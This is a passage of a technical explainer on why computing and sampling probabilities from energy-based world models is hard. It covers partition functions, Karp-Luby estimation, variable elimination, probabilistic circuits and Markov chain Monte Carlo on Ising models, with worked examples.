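They also prove that sampling is hard. A sampler's *total variation distance* from a model is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. If the distance is 1/12, the sampler's answer to every unconditional yes-or-no question is within 1/12 of the model's. Long and Servedio show that no efficient randomized algorithm can build such a sampler for every machine, unless RP = NP. (RP is a class of problems with efficient randomized algorithms that can err only when the right answer is yes.)

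The proof uses the chain-rule procedure with very rough estimates. Each step uses samples to estimate the probability of one visible unit, fixes the unit at its more common value, and moves on to the next. The estimates may be off by as much as 0.25. Since the chosen value has an estimated probability of at least 0.5, its true probability is at least 0.25, and the estimate is wrong by a factor of at most two. After n steps, the product is within a factor of 2ⁿ of the right answer. The theorem about Z rules out even an approximation this rough. To fix a unit, the procedure applies the penalty trick inside the machine by adding a hidden unit with very strong links that hold the visible unit in place.

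The theorem requires that link strengths be allowed to grow slightly faster than the number of units. With links that strong, the lowest-energy states can dominate the sum, and the proof relies on the difficulty of finding the lowest energy. Searching for the lowest energy instead of computing the sum would therefore not avoid the problem for these machines.

When the energy function is a black box, we can prove the problem is hard without assuming any conjecture. Suppose all 2³⁰⁰ states have energy 0, except perhaps one randomly placed state with energy −300. If that state exists, its weight is about 10¹³⁰, compared with 10⁹⁰ for all the others combined. The probability of rain is almost 1 if the state exists and is rainy, and 0.5 if it doesn't exist. Someone who can only look up energies one state at a time has essentially no chance of finding it. To do better, they have to know something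 about how the energy function works.

Language models that produce one symbol at a time can be run forwards, which makes them easy to sample. But *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2021) shows that they can't represent some distributions well enough even to solve easy related decision problems. More data and training don't help unless the number of parameters grows faster than any fixed power of the text's length. The paper presents energy-based models as one way around this, though they give up efficient sampling.

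### When no amount of computing is enough

The sums so far could all be computed in principle, given enough time, because even 2³⁰⁰ states is a finite number. For energy functions over texts of unlimited length, the sum may be impossible to compute even in principle. *On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions In Energy-Based Sequence Models* (Lin and McCarthy, 2022) constructs a model in which a computer can quickly find the weight of any text, but no algorithm can find the total weight of all texts.

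In these models, each text is a string of zeros and ones. A string of length n starts with weight 1/3ⁿ⁺¹, and the starting weights of all possible strings add up to 1. Each model is built around a computer program that takes no input. If a string is a complete and correct record of that program running until it stops, k is added to the string's weight. Checking a record is easy, and there is at most one, because the program always does the same thing. The partition function Z is therefore 1 + k if the program eventually stops and 1 if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it stops, so no algorithm can compute Z for every such model.

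Lin and McCarthy prove that no randomized algorithm can even approximate Z to within any fixed factor with a probability above two thirds. Yes-or-no questions have the same problem, even when they seem unrelated to the program. The empty string has weight 1/3, so with k = 1 the probability that a text is empty is 1/6 if the program stops and 1/3 if it doesn't. Comparing the weights of two given strings is still easy, and Lin and McCarthy note that their results don't rule this out.

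They show that an idealized Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can implement energy functions like these. Unlike a real Transformer, it computes with unlimited numerical precision. Limiting the length of the texts also makes Z computable, because the sum becomes finite. But they add that for expressive models, Z may still be impossible to approximate in practice, except for very short texts. Likewise, every answer from a world model with a fixed list of yes-or-no variables is computable, but some may take longer than the age of the universe to compute.

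### How much the worst case matters

Apart from the randomly hidden state, these results are about the worst case. They rule out an efficient method that works for every model, but not one that works for nearly every model anyone cares about. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference* makes this point right after presenting the hardness results, and adds that there is often structure to exploit. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* raises a similar objection to arguments that language models face fundamental computational limits. It argues that even the ones that can be made formal are far from proofs, often because worst-case results don't account for average difficulty.

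Littman's experiments from 1999 show that a problem ranked lower in complexity theory can take more work to solve in practice. He generated 1,000 random formulas with 20 variables and measured how much work one algorithm needed to solve several kinds of problems about them. In complexity theory, the majority question, whether enough settings make a formula true, ranks above satisfiability but below two problems that mix free choices with chance. In the experiments, the majority question was the hardest of the four.

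Littman's explanation is that choices are easier to prune than chance outcomes. If one value of a free variable already gives a good enough result, the algorithm can ignore the other value. In a probability calculation, both values contribute, so the algorithm usually has to explore both. Formulas with 20 variables are tiny, and random formulas don't resemble a world model, so these results are weak evidence about any particular model today. They do suggest that probabilities can be hard to compute on typical problems as well as on contrived ones.

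Long and Servedio see their theorems as a reason to investigate why restricted Boltzmann machines work well in practice. They suggest that trained machines may have weaker links than the theorems require.

Exact answers from a Bayesian network can be computed efficiently if each variable has few possible values and the network has a small *treewidth*, a measure of how far its graph is from a tree. Approximate answers are easier to compute if the tables contain no extreme probabilities. Dagum and Luby's *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (1997) ties the hardness of approximation to networks that allow conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. The alarm example had both certain rules and a backup event with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, concludes that determinism is the main obstacle, because near-certain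 rules make it possible to encode a logic puzzle in a network.

Kwisthout reports that efficient sampling algorithms exist when the tables avoid extreme values and only a few variables have been observed. Even with such tables, if there is no limit on the number of observations, guaranteeing an additive error just below one half is NP-hard again.

These conditions are hard to meet in the more ambitious world models. The 2026 design from Bengio's group includes statements of mathematics and code, whose logical connections rule out moderate probabilities, and a useful context may contain thousands of observations. A neural network that takes a whole world state as input can link every variable to every other, which makes the treewidth as large as possible. Questions about such a model may still be easy to answer, but none of these guarantees covers them.

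## Exact answers and the structure of the proposition

Three hundred fair coins are one of the simplest world models. Every state has energy 0 and therefore weight 1, so the partition function is exactly 2³⁰⁰, with no need to compute or estimate it. The probability that a particular ten of the coins all land heads is just as easy to find.

Finding P(yes) for a logical formula about the coins requires the hidden sum again. As with the formula inside a Bayesian network, this means counting the coin settings that satisfy the formula, which is #P-hard. Knowing Z doesn't help, because the difficulty comes from the structure of the proposition and not from the energies.

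Models with no partition function to compute therefore have the same problem. A language model gives an exact probability to any complete text, but the probability that its answer will contradict itself is the sum of the probabilities of all self-contradictory answers. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, notes that such models can score a complete state and draw samples, but that their marginals are hard to compute.

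If the coins are biased, the count becomes weighted. *Weighted model counting* gives a weight to each value of each variable, multiplies these to get the weight of a state, and adds up the weights of the states that make a formula true. Logicians call such a state a "model" of the formula. The total over all states is easy to compute because it is a product of one small sum per variable.

Energies that link variables can be moved into the formula. Suppose the energy is 2 units higher when it rains while the sprinkler is running. We can add a variable t, require it to be true exactly when both conditions hold, and give it weight exp(−2) when true and 1 when false. After we do this for every link, each variable has its own separate weight, and the formula contains everything else. This fits the terminology in *Distribution-Aware Sampling and Weighted Model Counting for SAT* (2014), which lists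 "partition function computation" as another name for weighted model counting. The conversion is also useful in practice, since weighted model counters are the state of the art for exact inference in Bayesian networks, according to *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024).

### At least one of these harms

The form of the proposition matters a great deal for approximate answers. A list of harms, each requiring a few things to go wrong together, is an "or" of simple conditions. Exact counting is #P-hard even for these propositions, but in 1983 Richard Karp and Michael Luby found an efficient way to approximate the count.

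Suppose a greenhouse loses its plants if they freeze or dry out. They freeze if the power fails in a week with frost, and they dry out if it fails in a week with a dry spell. In any week, a power failure has probability 0.01, frost 0.1 and a dry spell 0.3, all independent. Freezing then has probability 0.001 and drying out 0.003. Their sum, 0.004, is too high, because it counts the weeks with both harms twice. The Karp-Luby estimator corrects for this by sampling:

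1. Pick one harm at random, in proportion to its probability. Here that means freezing a quarter of the time and drying out three quarters of the time.
2. Make that harm happen by fixing the variables it requires, and draw all the other variables as usual.
3. Count how many of the listed harms occur in the resulting world. Call this number L and record 1/L.
4. Multiply the average of the recorded values by the sum of the harms' probabilities.

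A world with both harms can be sampled through either one, so recording 1/2 each time makes it count once overall. In the greenhouse, L is 2 in 15 percent of the samples and 1 in the rest. The average of 1/L is therefore 0.925, and the estimate approaches 0.925 × 0.004 = 0.0037. Calculating the probability directly gives the same result, 0.01 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.0037.

Simulating ordinary weeks would give the same answer much more slowly, because only one week in 270 contains a loss. Reducing the standard error to 1 percent of the answer takes about 2.7 million ordinary weeks, but only about 370 Karp-Luby samples. If the power failure were a million times rarer, plain simulation would be impractical, while Karp-Luby would still need about 370 samples. With m harms on the list, the average of 1/L lies between 1/m and 1, so the number of samples needed grows at most in proportion to m.

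Recent programs can handle very long lists. Burkhardt, Harris and Schmitt (2026), in *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting*, save time by not computing L in full. They check the conditions one at a time and discard a sample once the number of true conditions passes a random cut-off. The cut-off is drawn so that a sample with L true conditions is kept with probability exactly 1/L, so the fraction of samples kept estimates the average of 1/L. With a target error of 5 percent, their program took 12 seconds on a formula with 100,000 variables and 100,000 conditions, while a classic version of the method took five and a half hours. It took a little over six hours on a formula with 100 million variables and 100 million conditions.

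Sometimes the list of harms is too long to write down. Oveis Gharan (2026), in *DNF Counting and Unreliability*, explains David Karger's solution for a network whose links fail independently with equal probability. The network becomes disconnected if all the links across some cut fail, and a network with 100 nodes has about 6 × 10²⁹ cuts. If the smallest cut is fairly likely to fail, plain simulation works. Otherwise, Karger's method ignores the large cuts, which are very unlikely to fail, and uses Karp-Luby on the cuts with at most twice as many links as the smallest one. A network of n nodes has at most n⁴ of these, or 100 million here.

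Independence makes Karp-Luby easier to apply here than in most world models. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) lists three general requirements: computing the size of each set in the union, sampling from each set, and testing whether a sample belongs to the others. Karp-Luby thus reduces a question about the whole list of harms to questions about each harm, which still have to be answered. For a world model with a complicated energy function, the "size" of a harm is its probability, which is another yes-or-no answer with its own hidden sum. Sampling worlds in which the harm occurs may also be hard.

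### Every safeguard holds

Suppose each safeguard has several components and holds if at least one of them works. "Every safeguard holds" is then an "and" of "or" clauses. No efficient method gives a good relative approximation for all propositions of this form unless NP = RP.

If the clauses can contain negations, this follows from the difficulty of telling whether the probability is zero. The safeguards contain no negations, so it is always possible for all of them to hold, but the probability can still be hard to approximate. According to *FPTAS for Counting Monotone CNF* (2013), an efficient approximation exists if each variable appears in at most five clauses, but none exists in general once a variable can appear in six, unless NP = RP. So if each component can work or fail with equal probability, sharing components among six or more safeguards can be enough to make the probability hard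 to approximate. (The assumption can't simply be dropped. If NP did equal RP, every #P problem would have an efficient relative approximation, as *Relating counting complexity to non-uniform probability measures* (2017) shows.)

"Every safeguard holds" is the opposite of "at least one safeguard fails". A safeguard fails when all its components fail, so "at least one safeguard fails" is an "or" of simple conditions. Karp-Luby can estimate the probability of such an "or", and subtracting the result from 1 gives an estimate of the probability that every safeguard holds.

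Subtracting the estimated probability of a failure from 1 works well when the safeguards are reliable. If the estimate is 0.001, give or take 5 percent, the probability that everything holds is 0.999, give or take 0.00005. But if all the safeguards hold only one time in a million, the probability of a failure is 0.999999. An estimate within 5 percent of that could be 0.96, which would make the probability of everything holding 0.04 instead of 0.000001. *On Hashing-Based Approaches to Approximate DNF-Counting* (2017) explains that the "or" and "and" problems are equally hard to solve exactly but not equally hard to approximate, because a small relative error in a probability can be a huge relative error in its complement.

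The question of whether any listed harm will occur is therefore the more convenient kind to ask a guardrail, because it is an "or" over the harms. The inconvenient kind, an "and", tends to come from the context. If a thousand observations each have several possible causes, the worlds that explain them all must satisfy an "and" of a thousand clauses, and there may be very few such worlds. In that case, as with the rare alarm, estimates with a small additive error are useless.

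### Summing one variable at a time

Exact answers are feasible when the variables depend on one another in a simple enough pattern. For example, a weather model might treat each day as rainy or dry and add 1 unit of energy for every change from one day to the next. If it rains on day 1, what is the probability of rain on day 4?

Adding up all eight possible histories would work, but their number doubles with each extra day. *Variable elimination* needs only two running totals, one for the histories that end in rain and one for those that end dry. With each extra day, the new rainy total is the old rainy total plus exp(−1), or 0.368, times the old dry total. The dry total works the same way with the roles reversed.

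| Day | Weight of histories ending in rain | Weight of histories ending dry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.368 |
| 3 | 1.135 | 0.736 |
| 4 | 1.406 | 1.153 |

The two numbers in the last row are Z_yes and Z_no, so the probability of rain is 1.406/2.559, or 55 percent. Day 3 depends on day 1 only through day 2, so once the totals for day 2 are ready, the calculation no longer needs day 1. A chain of 300 days therefore takes 299 such updates instead of a sum over 2²⁹⁹ histories.

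The same method works on a tree, starting at the tips of the branches and moving inward. Each branch contributes one total for each value of the variable where it joins the rest of the tree. Where branches meet, the method multiplies their totals for each value.

Eliminating a variable means summing over its values and storing the results in a table. The table needs an entry for every combination of values of the remaining variables that interact with the eliminated one. If there are k such yes-or-no variables, the table has 2ᵏ entries and links those k variables to one another. The treewidth is the largest k that arises under the best possible elimination order. It is 1 for a chain or any other tree. For a square grid of 17 by 17 variables it is 17, so elimination needs fewer than 100 million table entries instead of a sum over 10⁸⁷ states. As Peharz emphasizes, the amount of computation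 grows exponentially with the treewidth. If an energy function links all 300 variables to one another, elimination saves almost no computation.

The number of totals needed for an exact answer also depends on the structure of the proposition. "It rains on at least 100 of the 300 days" depends on every variable, but it needs only a separate pair of totals for each possible number of rainy days so far, about 600 totals in all. For "The weather of the last 150 days repeats that of the first 150", going through the days in order would require a separate total for every possible weather pattern in the first half, about 10⁴⁵ of them. Pairing day 1 with day 151, day 2 with day 152 and so on reduces this to four totals, one for each combination of the first pair's weather and the current pair's weather. The number of totals stays small if a single order suits both the model and the proposition.

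### Circuits that can sum in one pass

A *probabilistic circuit* builds the easy sums into the model from the start. It is a network of additions and multiplications whose inputs are simple distributions, usually over one variable each. A very small circuit for rain and wet grass might mix two kinds of day:

P(rain, grass) = 0.3 · P₁(rain) · P₁(grass) + 0.7 · P₂(rain) · P₂(grass)

On the first kind of day, rain has probability 0.8 and wet grass 0.9. On the second kind, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3. Setting both grass inputs to 1 and evaluating the circuit gives the probability of rain, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. The probability of rain given wet grass takes two passes through the circuit, one for rain together with wet grass (0.237) and one for wet grass alone (0.48). Dividing the first by the second gives 0.49.

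The shortcut works because each input's probabilities add up to 1, but only if the circuit has two properties. One is *decomposability*, which means that the factors of a product never share a variable. Without it, the sum of a product doesn't split into a product of sums. If a circuit multiplied two copies of a rain distribution with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the true sum would be 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but the shortcut would replace both copies with 1 and give 1.

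*Smoothness* means that all the terms of an addition involve the same variables. Suppose one term included the sprinkler and another left it out. Summing over "on" and "off" should count the term without it twice, but replacing inputs with 1 would count that term once. *On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (2017) explains that decomposability rules out conflicting values for a variable and smoothness rules out missing ones. Smoothness is also easier to obtain, because one can add the missing inputs with a moderate amount of computation.

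When a circuit has both properties, each sum over a hidden variable moves down through the additions and multiplications until it reaches a single input. *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which applies circuits to language models, describes this as the step that turns an exponentially large sum into local computations. According to Peharz, the time to compute any marginal is proportional to the number of connections in the circuit. However, some distributions that can be described compactly as a graph of linked variables need an exponentially large circuit.

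One pass is enough for questions that fix some variables and ignore the rest. A complicated formula requires a second circuit that outputs 1 in the yes states and 0 in the no states. Multiplying the two circuits gives a third, and a pass through it computes Z_yes. But a product of two arbitrary circuits may not be decomposable, because both contain the same variables. The circuits have to be compatible, one of the conditions that *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (2024) works out for combining such operations. Zhang, Dang and colleagues explain in *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (2025) that if both circuits split the variables into groups according to the same tree, the product is at most quadratically larger.

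But the formula's own circuit may be huge. If the model's tree separates the first 150 days from the last 150, any compatible circuit for "the weather repeats" needs roughly the 10⁴⁵ totals described earlier. Variable elimination can use a new order for each question, whereas a trained circuit has a tree that is already fixed.

### How circuits compare with unrestricted models

Circuits have become much larger. Zhang and colleagues use hidden Markov models, which are chain-shaped circuits with one hidden variable per position in a text. Their largest model has 2¹⁹ running totals, or about half a million, compared with two in the weather example. Updating them would normally take 2³⁸ multiplications per character. They replace the full table of connections with two sparse layers, which reduces the number of multiplications by a factor of about 360.

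On text8, a test of predicting text one character at a time, this model scored 1.57 bits per character (lower is better), compared with 1.69 for an ordinary hidden Markov model and at most 1.47 for the best diffusion model in the comparison. The gap between the circuit and the diffusion model was much wider on a test with a vocabulary of 8,192 word pieces. The circuit's perplexity, the effective number of equally likely choices for the next piece, was 190, compared with at most 40 for the same diffusion method. On small ImageNet pictures, a circuit needed 4.62 bits per color value and a diffusion model needed 3.72.

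Circuits do better on tables of data. In *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues (2026) compared them with energy-based models and others on 29 datasets, scoring how well each model classified rows and how realistic its generated rows were. On the five larger tables, the circuit scored 0.87 for realism, on a scale where real data scores 1 and drawing each column independently scores 0. Three energy-based models scored between 0.43 and 0.48, and the best of them classified only slightly better than the circuit. On the 24 smaller tables, the circuit was the weakest classifier of the models that could do both tasks, and TabICL, a network pretrained on synthetic tables, did much better than it on both. For data of this kind, a model can provide exact marginals without losing much accuracy if it has enough rows to learn from.

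Making circuits even larger may not close the gap for text and images. *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (2026) reports that adding components often brings diminishing returns as training gets harder. In *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the gap with Transformers to two causes. One is that a circuit predicts the next word with a weighted average of a limited number of distributions, and an average can't be more sharply peaked than the most peaked distribution in it. When they gave a hidden Markov model a Transformer's output layer, it roughly matched a small Transformer on a standard collection of newspaper text. But that output layer isn't made of the circuit's sums and products, so exact marginals are no longer guaranteed.

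The other cause is the fixed tree. Zhao and colleagues built one dataset in which symbols depended on their neighbors and another in which they were copied from far away, like the repeating weather. A circuit whose tree suited the data had a loss of about 3.15, close to the Transformer's 3.02. Swapping the trees doubled the loss to about 6.3. Real text mixes both patterns, and a Transformer can connect different positions in each sentence.

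They also tried combining circuits with different trees under a single addition, which keeps decomposability and therefore exact marginals. This reduced the loss from 6.22 to 5.43 on a mixture of the two artificial datasets but did not help on the newspaper text. It also makes complicated propositions harder to handle, because the formula's circuit would have to be compatible with every tree instead of just one.

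## Answering by sampling world states

A proposition that would need an enormous circuit can still be easy to check in a single world state. To check whether the last 150 days of a weather history repeat the first 150, a computer only has to compare 150 pairs of days. This suggests estimating a proposition's probability by drawing world states with probability proportional to their weight, checking the proposition in each one, and reporting the fraction in which it is true. This method doesn't require computing Z or the mass of either side. If 290 out of 1,000 states drawn from the garden are rainy, the estimated probability of rain is 0.29.

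The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the size of the model. Each draw gives a yes with probability P(yes), like a toss of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, says that after n independent draws, the chance that the fraction is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05, so

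n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400

The garden with 300 variables needs no more draws than the one with three. The same draws can also be reused for many questions. About 53,000 are enough to answer a thousand questions, all to within 0.01, again with 95 percent confidence. Dividing the error by ten takes a hundred times as many draws.

### Rare events and rare contexts

An error of 0.01 is too large to be useful for an event with a probability of one in a million. More than 98 percent of the time, 18,400 draws wouldn't contain the event, and the estimate would be zero. *Sampling and counting*, a textbook chapter on randomized algorithms, gives the relative variance of a single draw as 1/P − 1, where P is the probability of the event. Averaging n draws divides this by n. A standard error of 10 percent of P requires a relative variance of 0.01, which takes about 100 million draws, and about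 100 of those will contain the event.

A guardrail might only need to know that the probability of harm is below some limit. If n draws contain no harm, they rule out any probability above about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. So about 300 harmless draws are enough for a limit of 1 percent, but a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million.

If the sampler discards every state that contradicts the context, the average number of draws per usable state is one divided by the probability of the context. When the context is wet grass, getting 18,400 usable states takes about 40,000 draws. When the context is 30 independent observations that each had an even chance of turning out differently, getting the same number takes about 20 trillion draws.

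The alternative is to fix the observed variables and draw only the others. This wastes no draws, but it requires a sampler for the restricted energy function, which may be harder to build than one for the original.

### Walking from state to state

So far we have assumed that the states come from somewhere, but an energy function only scores them. The usual way to get samples from one is *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which changes a single state little by little instead of drawing each state from scratch. Its original form is the Metropolis algorithm of the early 1950s, according to Gabrié (2026), in *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling*. For yes-or-no variables, it can work like this:

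1. Start in any state w.
2. Propose a new state w′ by flipping one variable chosen at random.
3. Compute the difference in energy, E(w′) − E(w).
4. If the energy goes down or stays the same, move to w′. If it goes up, move with probability exp(−(E(w′) − E(w))) and otherwise stay at w.
5. Record the current state, even if it hasn't changed, and return to step 2.

Step 4 depends only on how probable w′ is compared with w. Both probabilities have Z in the denominator, so Z cancels, and we need only the energies of w and w′ to compare them.

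Two garden states illustrate why this gives the right frequencies. The most ordinary state has probability 0.505. The state that differs from it only in having rain has 3 units more energy and probability 0.025. From the ordinary state, a chain proposes rain a third of the time and accepts with probability exp(−3), or about 0.05. From the rainy state, it proposes dry weather a third of the time and always accepts. If the chain is in each state with the right probability, it therefore makes the two moves equally often, each on about 0.8 percent of steps. This property is called *detailed balance*. Because it holds for every pair of states, a chain that has the right probabilities at one step also has them at the next. A chain that can reach every state and doesn't cycle with a fixed period also approaches those probabilities from any starting point.

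This guarantee sets no limit on how long convergence takes. The *mixing time* is the number of steps a chain needs, from the worst starting point, before its distribution is close to the model's. Even in the garden, successive steps are far from independent. All three neighbors of the ordinary state have energies of 3 or more, so the chain stays there for about 35 steps at a time. A record of 18,400 steps therefore gives estimates only as accurate as those from far fewer independent draws.

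### "Most spins are up"

The Ising model, a simple model of magnetism, shows how badly sampling can fail. Each site of a grid has a spin that points up or down. Suppose the grid is 101 by 101 and each pair of neighbors pointing in opposite directions adds 2 units of energy, which makes neighbors more likely to match. The probability that most spins are up is exactly one half, because flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so the yes and no sides have equal mass, and the odd number of spins rules out ties.

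Running a Metropolis chain that starts with every spin up won't reveal this. To get to a state with mostly down spins, the chain has to pass through one with almost equal numbers of each. The lowest-energy state of that kind has a boundary running across the grid, with about a hundred disagreeing pairs. That adds about 200 units of energy, so the state has about 10⁻⁸⁷ times the weight of the starting state. There are many places to draw the boundary, but not nearly enough to offset the low weight.

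In practice, the chain never crosses, so most spins are up in every state it records. Someone who treats 18,400 widely spaced records as independent will therefore report a probability of 100 percent, give or take 1 percentage point. A chain that starts with every spin down gives 0 percent with the same margin of error.

This happens only if the links are strong or, equivalently, the temperature is low. On a large square grid, the two modes separate once a disagreement adds more than about 0.88 to the energy. Gheissari and Sinclair (2021), in *Low-temperature Ising dynamics with random initializations*, describe how link strength affects mixing time on a grid of N spins whose edges wrap around. A chain that updates one spin at a time mixes in about N log N steps when the links are weaker than this threshold, but needs a number of steps exponential in the side length when they are stronger.

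The error caused by a stuck chain depends on the question. For "Do these two neighboring spins agree?", the probability of yes is the same in both modes, so a chain that visits only one mode can still answer correctly. "Are most spins up?" is the worst kind of question because the answer is yes in one mode and no in the other. Samples from one mode, however thorough, can't be used to estimate how much weight the other has.

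One repair is to toss a coin to decide whether to start with all spins up or all spins down. Gheissari and Sinclair prove that this works on the wraparound square grid, and that the chain then needs only slightly more than N steps. But the answer of one half now comes from the coin. Suppose we change the model so that each up spin lowers the energy by 0.0001. Over 10,201 spins this adds up to about 1 nat in favor of up, so the correct answer becomes about 73 percent. The change is far too small to noticeably affect the chain within either mode, so the coin toss still gives 50 percent. To bias the coin correctly, we would need the ratio of the two modes' masses, which already determines the probability we are trying to estimate.

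### Getting around the barrier

In 1993 Mark Jerrum and Alistair Sinclair found a polynomial-time method for approximating Z in every *ferromagnetic* Ising model, meaning one in which each link gives matching spins a lower energy than differing ones. It works at any temperature and for any pattern of links. *An FPRAS for the Ferromagnetic Ising Model* (Oveis Gharan, 2024) goes through the proof, which replaces the spins with sets of links.

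Let a linked pair have energy −1 if its spins agree and +1 if they don't, which keeps the gap of 2. If s and t are the two spins, each +1 or −1, the pair multiplies a state's weight by

exp(s·t) = cosh(1) · (1 + s·t·tanh(1))

Multiplying this out over all the links gives one term for each set of links. When we sum over the spins, a term cancels if any spin touches an odd number of its links, because that spin's up and down contributions have opposite signs. For three spins in a triangle, only two sets survive, the empty one and the one with all three links. So Z = 8·cosh(1)³·(1 + tanh(1)³), or 42.4, which matches the sum of the eight original weights.

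A set of links has no overall direction, so the two modes are gone. All the surviving terms are positive, so a Metropolis chain can sample the sets by adding and removing links. The chain may also pass through sets that break the rule about odd numbers, at a penalty. If the penalty is a factor of 1/n for each spin that breaks the rule, the proven bound on the mixing time for n spins and m links grows as m³n⁶. This bound is polynomial, but for the 101 by 101 grid it is about 10³⁷ steps.

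The method estimates Z but doesn't directly produce spin states. Normally one could fix the spins one at a time, using estimates of Z to find the probability of each value. Randall and Wilson, in *Sampling Spin Configurations of an Ising System*, explain that this fails because fixing spins leads to models that are no longer ferromagnetic. They instead use a third version of the model, in which they decide one link at a time whether to include it. The included links join the spins into clusters, and a fair coin flip for each cluster sets its spins to up or down.

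The Swendsen-Wang algorithm, which physicists use in practice, relies on the same clusters. At each step it joins agreeing neighbors with probability 1 − exp(−2), or about 0.86, and then sets each cluster to up or down by a coin toss. When most spins in the grid are up, nearly all of them join one big cluster, so the chain switches between mostly up and mostly down about every other step. Guo and Jerrum (2016) proved in *Random cluster dynamics for the Ising model is rapidly mixing* that this algorithm mixes in polynomial time for any ferromagnetic Ising model at any temperature, but they add that the exponent in their bound is too high to be practical.

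These methods need spins that prefer to agree. If linked spins prefer to differ, even approximating Z is hard in general. Observed spins can also cause difficulty, because those observed up pull their neighbors up and those observed down pull them down. Liu, Lu and Zhang (2014), in *The Complexity of Ferromagnetic Two-spin Systems with External Fields*, note that Jerrum and Sinclair's method can handle a pull that is the same on every spin. If the pull differs from spin to spin, the problem becomes "#BIS-hard", meaning at least as hard as a counting problem that researchers use as a benchmark for approximations they suspect are infeasible.

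Other contexts make sampling easier. In *Polynomial mixing for 2D Ising with plus boundary conditions*, Ganguly and Gheissari (2026) fix all the spins on the edge of a square grid to up, which leaves only one dominant mode. They prove that the simple chain that updates one spin at a time mixes in polynomial time at every temperature below the critical one. The best previous bound was slightly worse than polynomial.

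### When a simple chain is enough

If the links are weak enough, there are no barriers to get around. Dobrushin's condition, the classic test, requires the absolute strengths of each spin's links to add up to less than 1. *A Spectral Condition for Spectral Gap* (2020) proves fast convergence under a weaker condition, that the matrix of link strengths has norm below 1. The norm measures how strongly the links can reinforce a single pattern across all the spins. *Rapid Mixing at the Uniqueness Threshold* (2024) reports that the number of steps then grows only as n log n.

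The two conditions differ a lot when each variable has many weak links of both signs. In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, a standard model of disordered magnets, every pair of spins has a random link with a typical strength of β/√n. With 10,000 spins, the strengths of one spin's links add up to about 80β, so Dobrushin's condition holds only for β below about 0.0125. The norm stays about the same for any number of spins.

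Two results from autumn 2026 go further and cover every β below 1. *Potential Hessian Ascent IV* (2026) gives a polynomial-time sampler, and *Sampling from the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model up to Criticality* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that simulated annealing also works. Simulated annealing starts at a high temperature, where the links have little effect, and gradually cools the system. Researchers believe that sampling this model becomes hard at β = 1.

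For models in general, the condition on the norm can't be relaxed much. *Fast mixing in Ising models with a negative spectral outlier* (2025) notes that one large positive eigenvalue, meaning one strongly reinforced pattern, can be enough to slow the chain dramatically. The simplest example is a model whose couplings favor agreement between every pair of spins. One strongly discouraged pattern need not slow the chain. *Optimality of Glauber dynamics for general-purpose Ising model sampling* (2023) gives evidence that no other general-purpose sampler can improve on the threshold, so doing better requires using knowledge of the particular model, as Jerrum and Sinclair did.

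A neural energy function has no matrix of link strengths to check. For such cases, Gabrié regards methods based on gradual cooling as the state of the art for distributions with several modes. These methods can still fail if the system changes abruptly as it cools. Protein simulations have a similar problem because a protein unfolds completely when it is hot, so its hot states contain little information about the folded one.

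### Sampling is as hard as approximate counting

A problem is *self-reducible* if fixing one variable leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. In 1986 Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved that such a problem has an efficient approximate sampler if and only if its solutions can be counted efficiently to within any chosen relative error. For weighted states, the count becomes the partition function, so sampling from a self-reducible problem does not avoid the difficulty of approximating that sum.

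*Sampling and counting* shows how to get a count from samples, using matchings, which are sets of links in a network that share no endpoints. The method removes the network's links one at a time until only the empty matching is left. Before each removal, it draws random matchings to estimate the fraction that don't use that link. The true fraction is always at least one half, because each matching that uses the link can be paired with a different one that doesn't, by dropping the link. The method therefore never has to estimate the probability of a rare event. One divided by the product of the estimated fractions estimates the number of matchings in the original network.

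With m links and a relative error of ε, about 75m²/ε² samples are enough. For 300 links and an error of 10 percent, that is 675 million samples, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible sets of links. Conversely, someone who can approximate counts can draw a state by working out the probability of each variable in turn, as in the chain-rule procedure.

Sampling avoids adding up 2³⁰⁰ terms, and 18,400 draws take little compute once an efficient sampler exists. But if a self-reducible family of models has no efficient approximation of Z, it also has no efficient sampler that works for all its members. A Markov chain sampler for such a family would take a long time to mix on some of its members.

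Sampling does avoid computing the sum exactly. Computing Z exactly is #P-hard for Ising models in general, as Dyer, Heinrich and colleagues (2021) note in *Polynomial-time approximation algorithms for the antiferromagnetic Ising model on line graphs*, but Jerrum and Sinclair's method approximates it efficiently for all ferromagnetic Ising models.

The theorem also doesn't cover every problem. According to *Counting and Sampling H-Colourings*, by Dyer, Goldberg and Jerrum, there is some evidence that the equivalence fails for #P as a whole. The theorem doesn't make probabilities in Bayesian networks easy to approximate either, because the easy way to sample from these networks draws from all worlds, not just those in which a given formula is true.

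### Neural networks as samplers

A neural network can learn to generate each state from scratch instead of changing an existing state step by step. In *Sampling two-dimensional spin systems with transformers*, Białas, Korcyl and colleagues (2026) train a small Transformer to generate an Ising grid in patches of 8 to 12 spins, much as a language model generates words. Training requires the energy function but no example states. The network also gives the probability of generating each state, so users can correct for its errors by weighting the states, as the next section explains.

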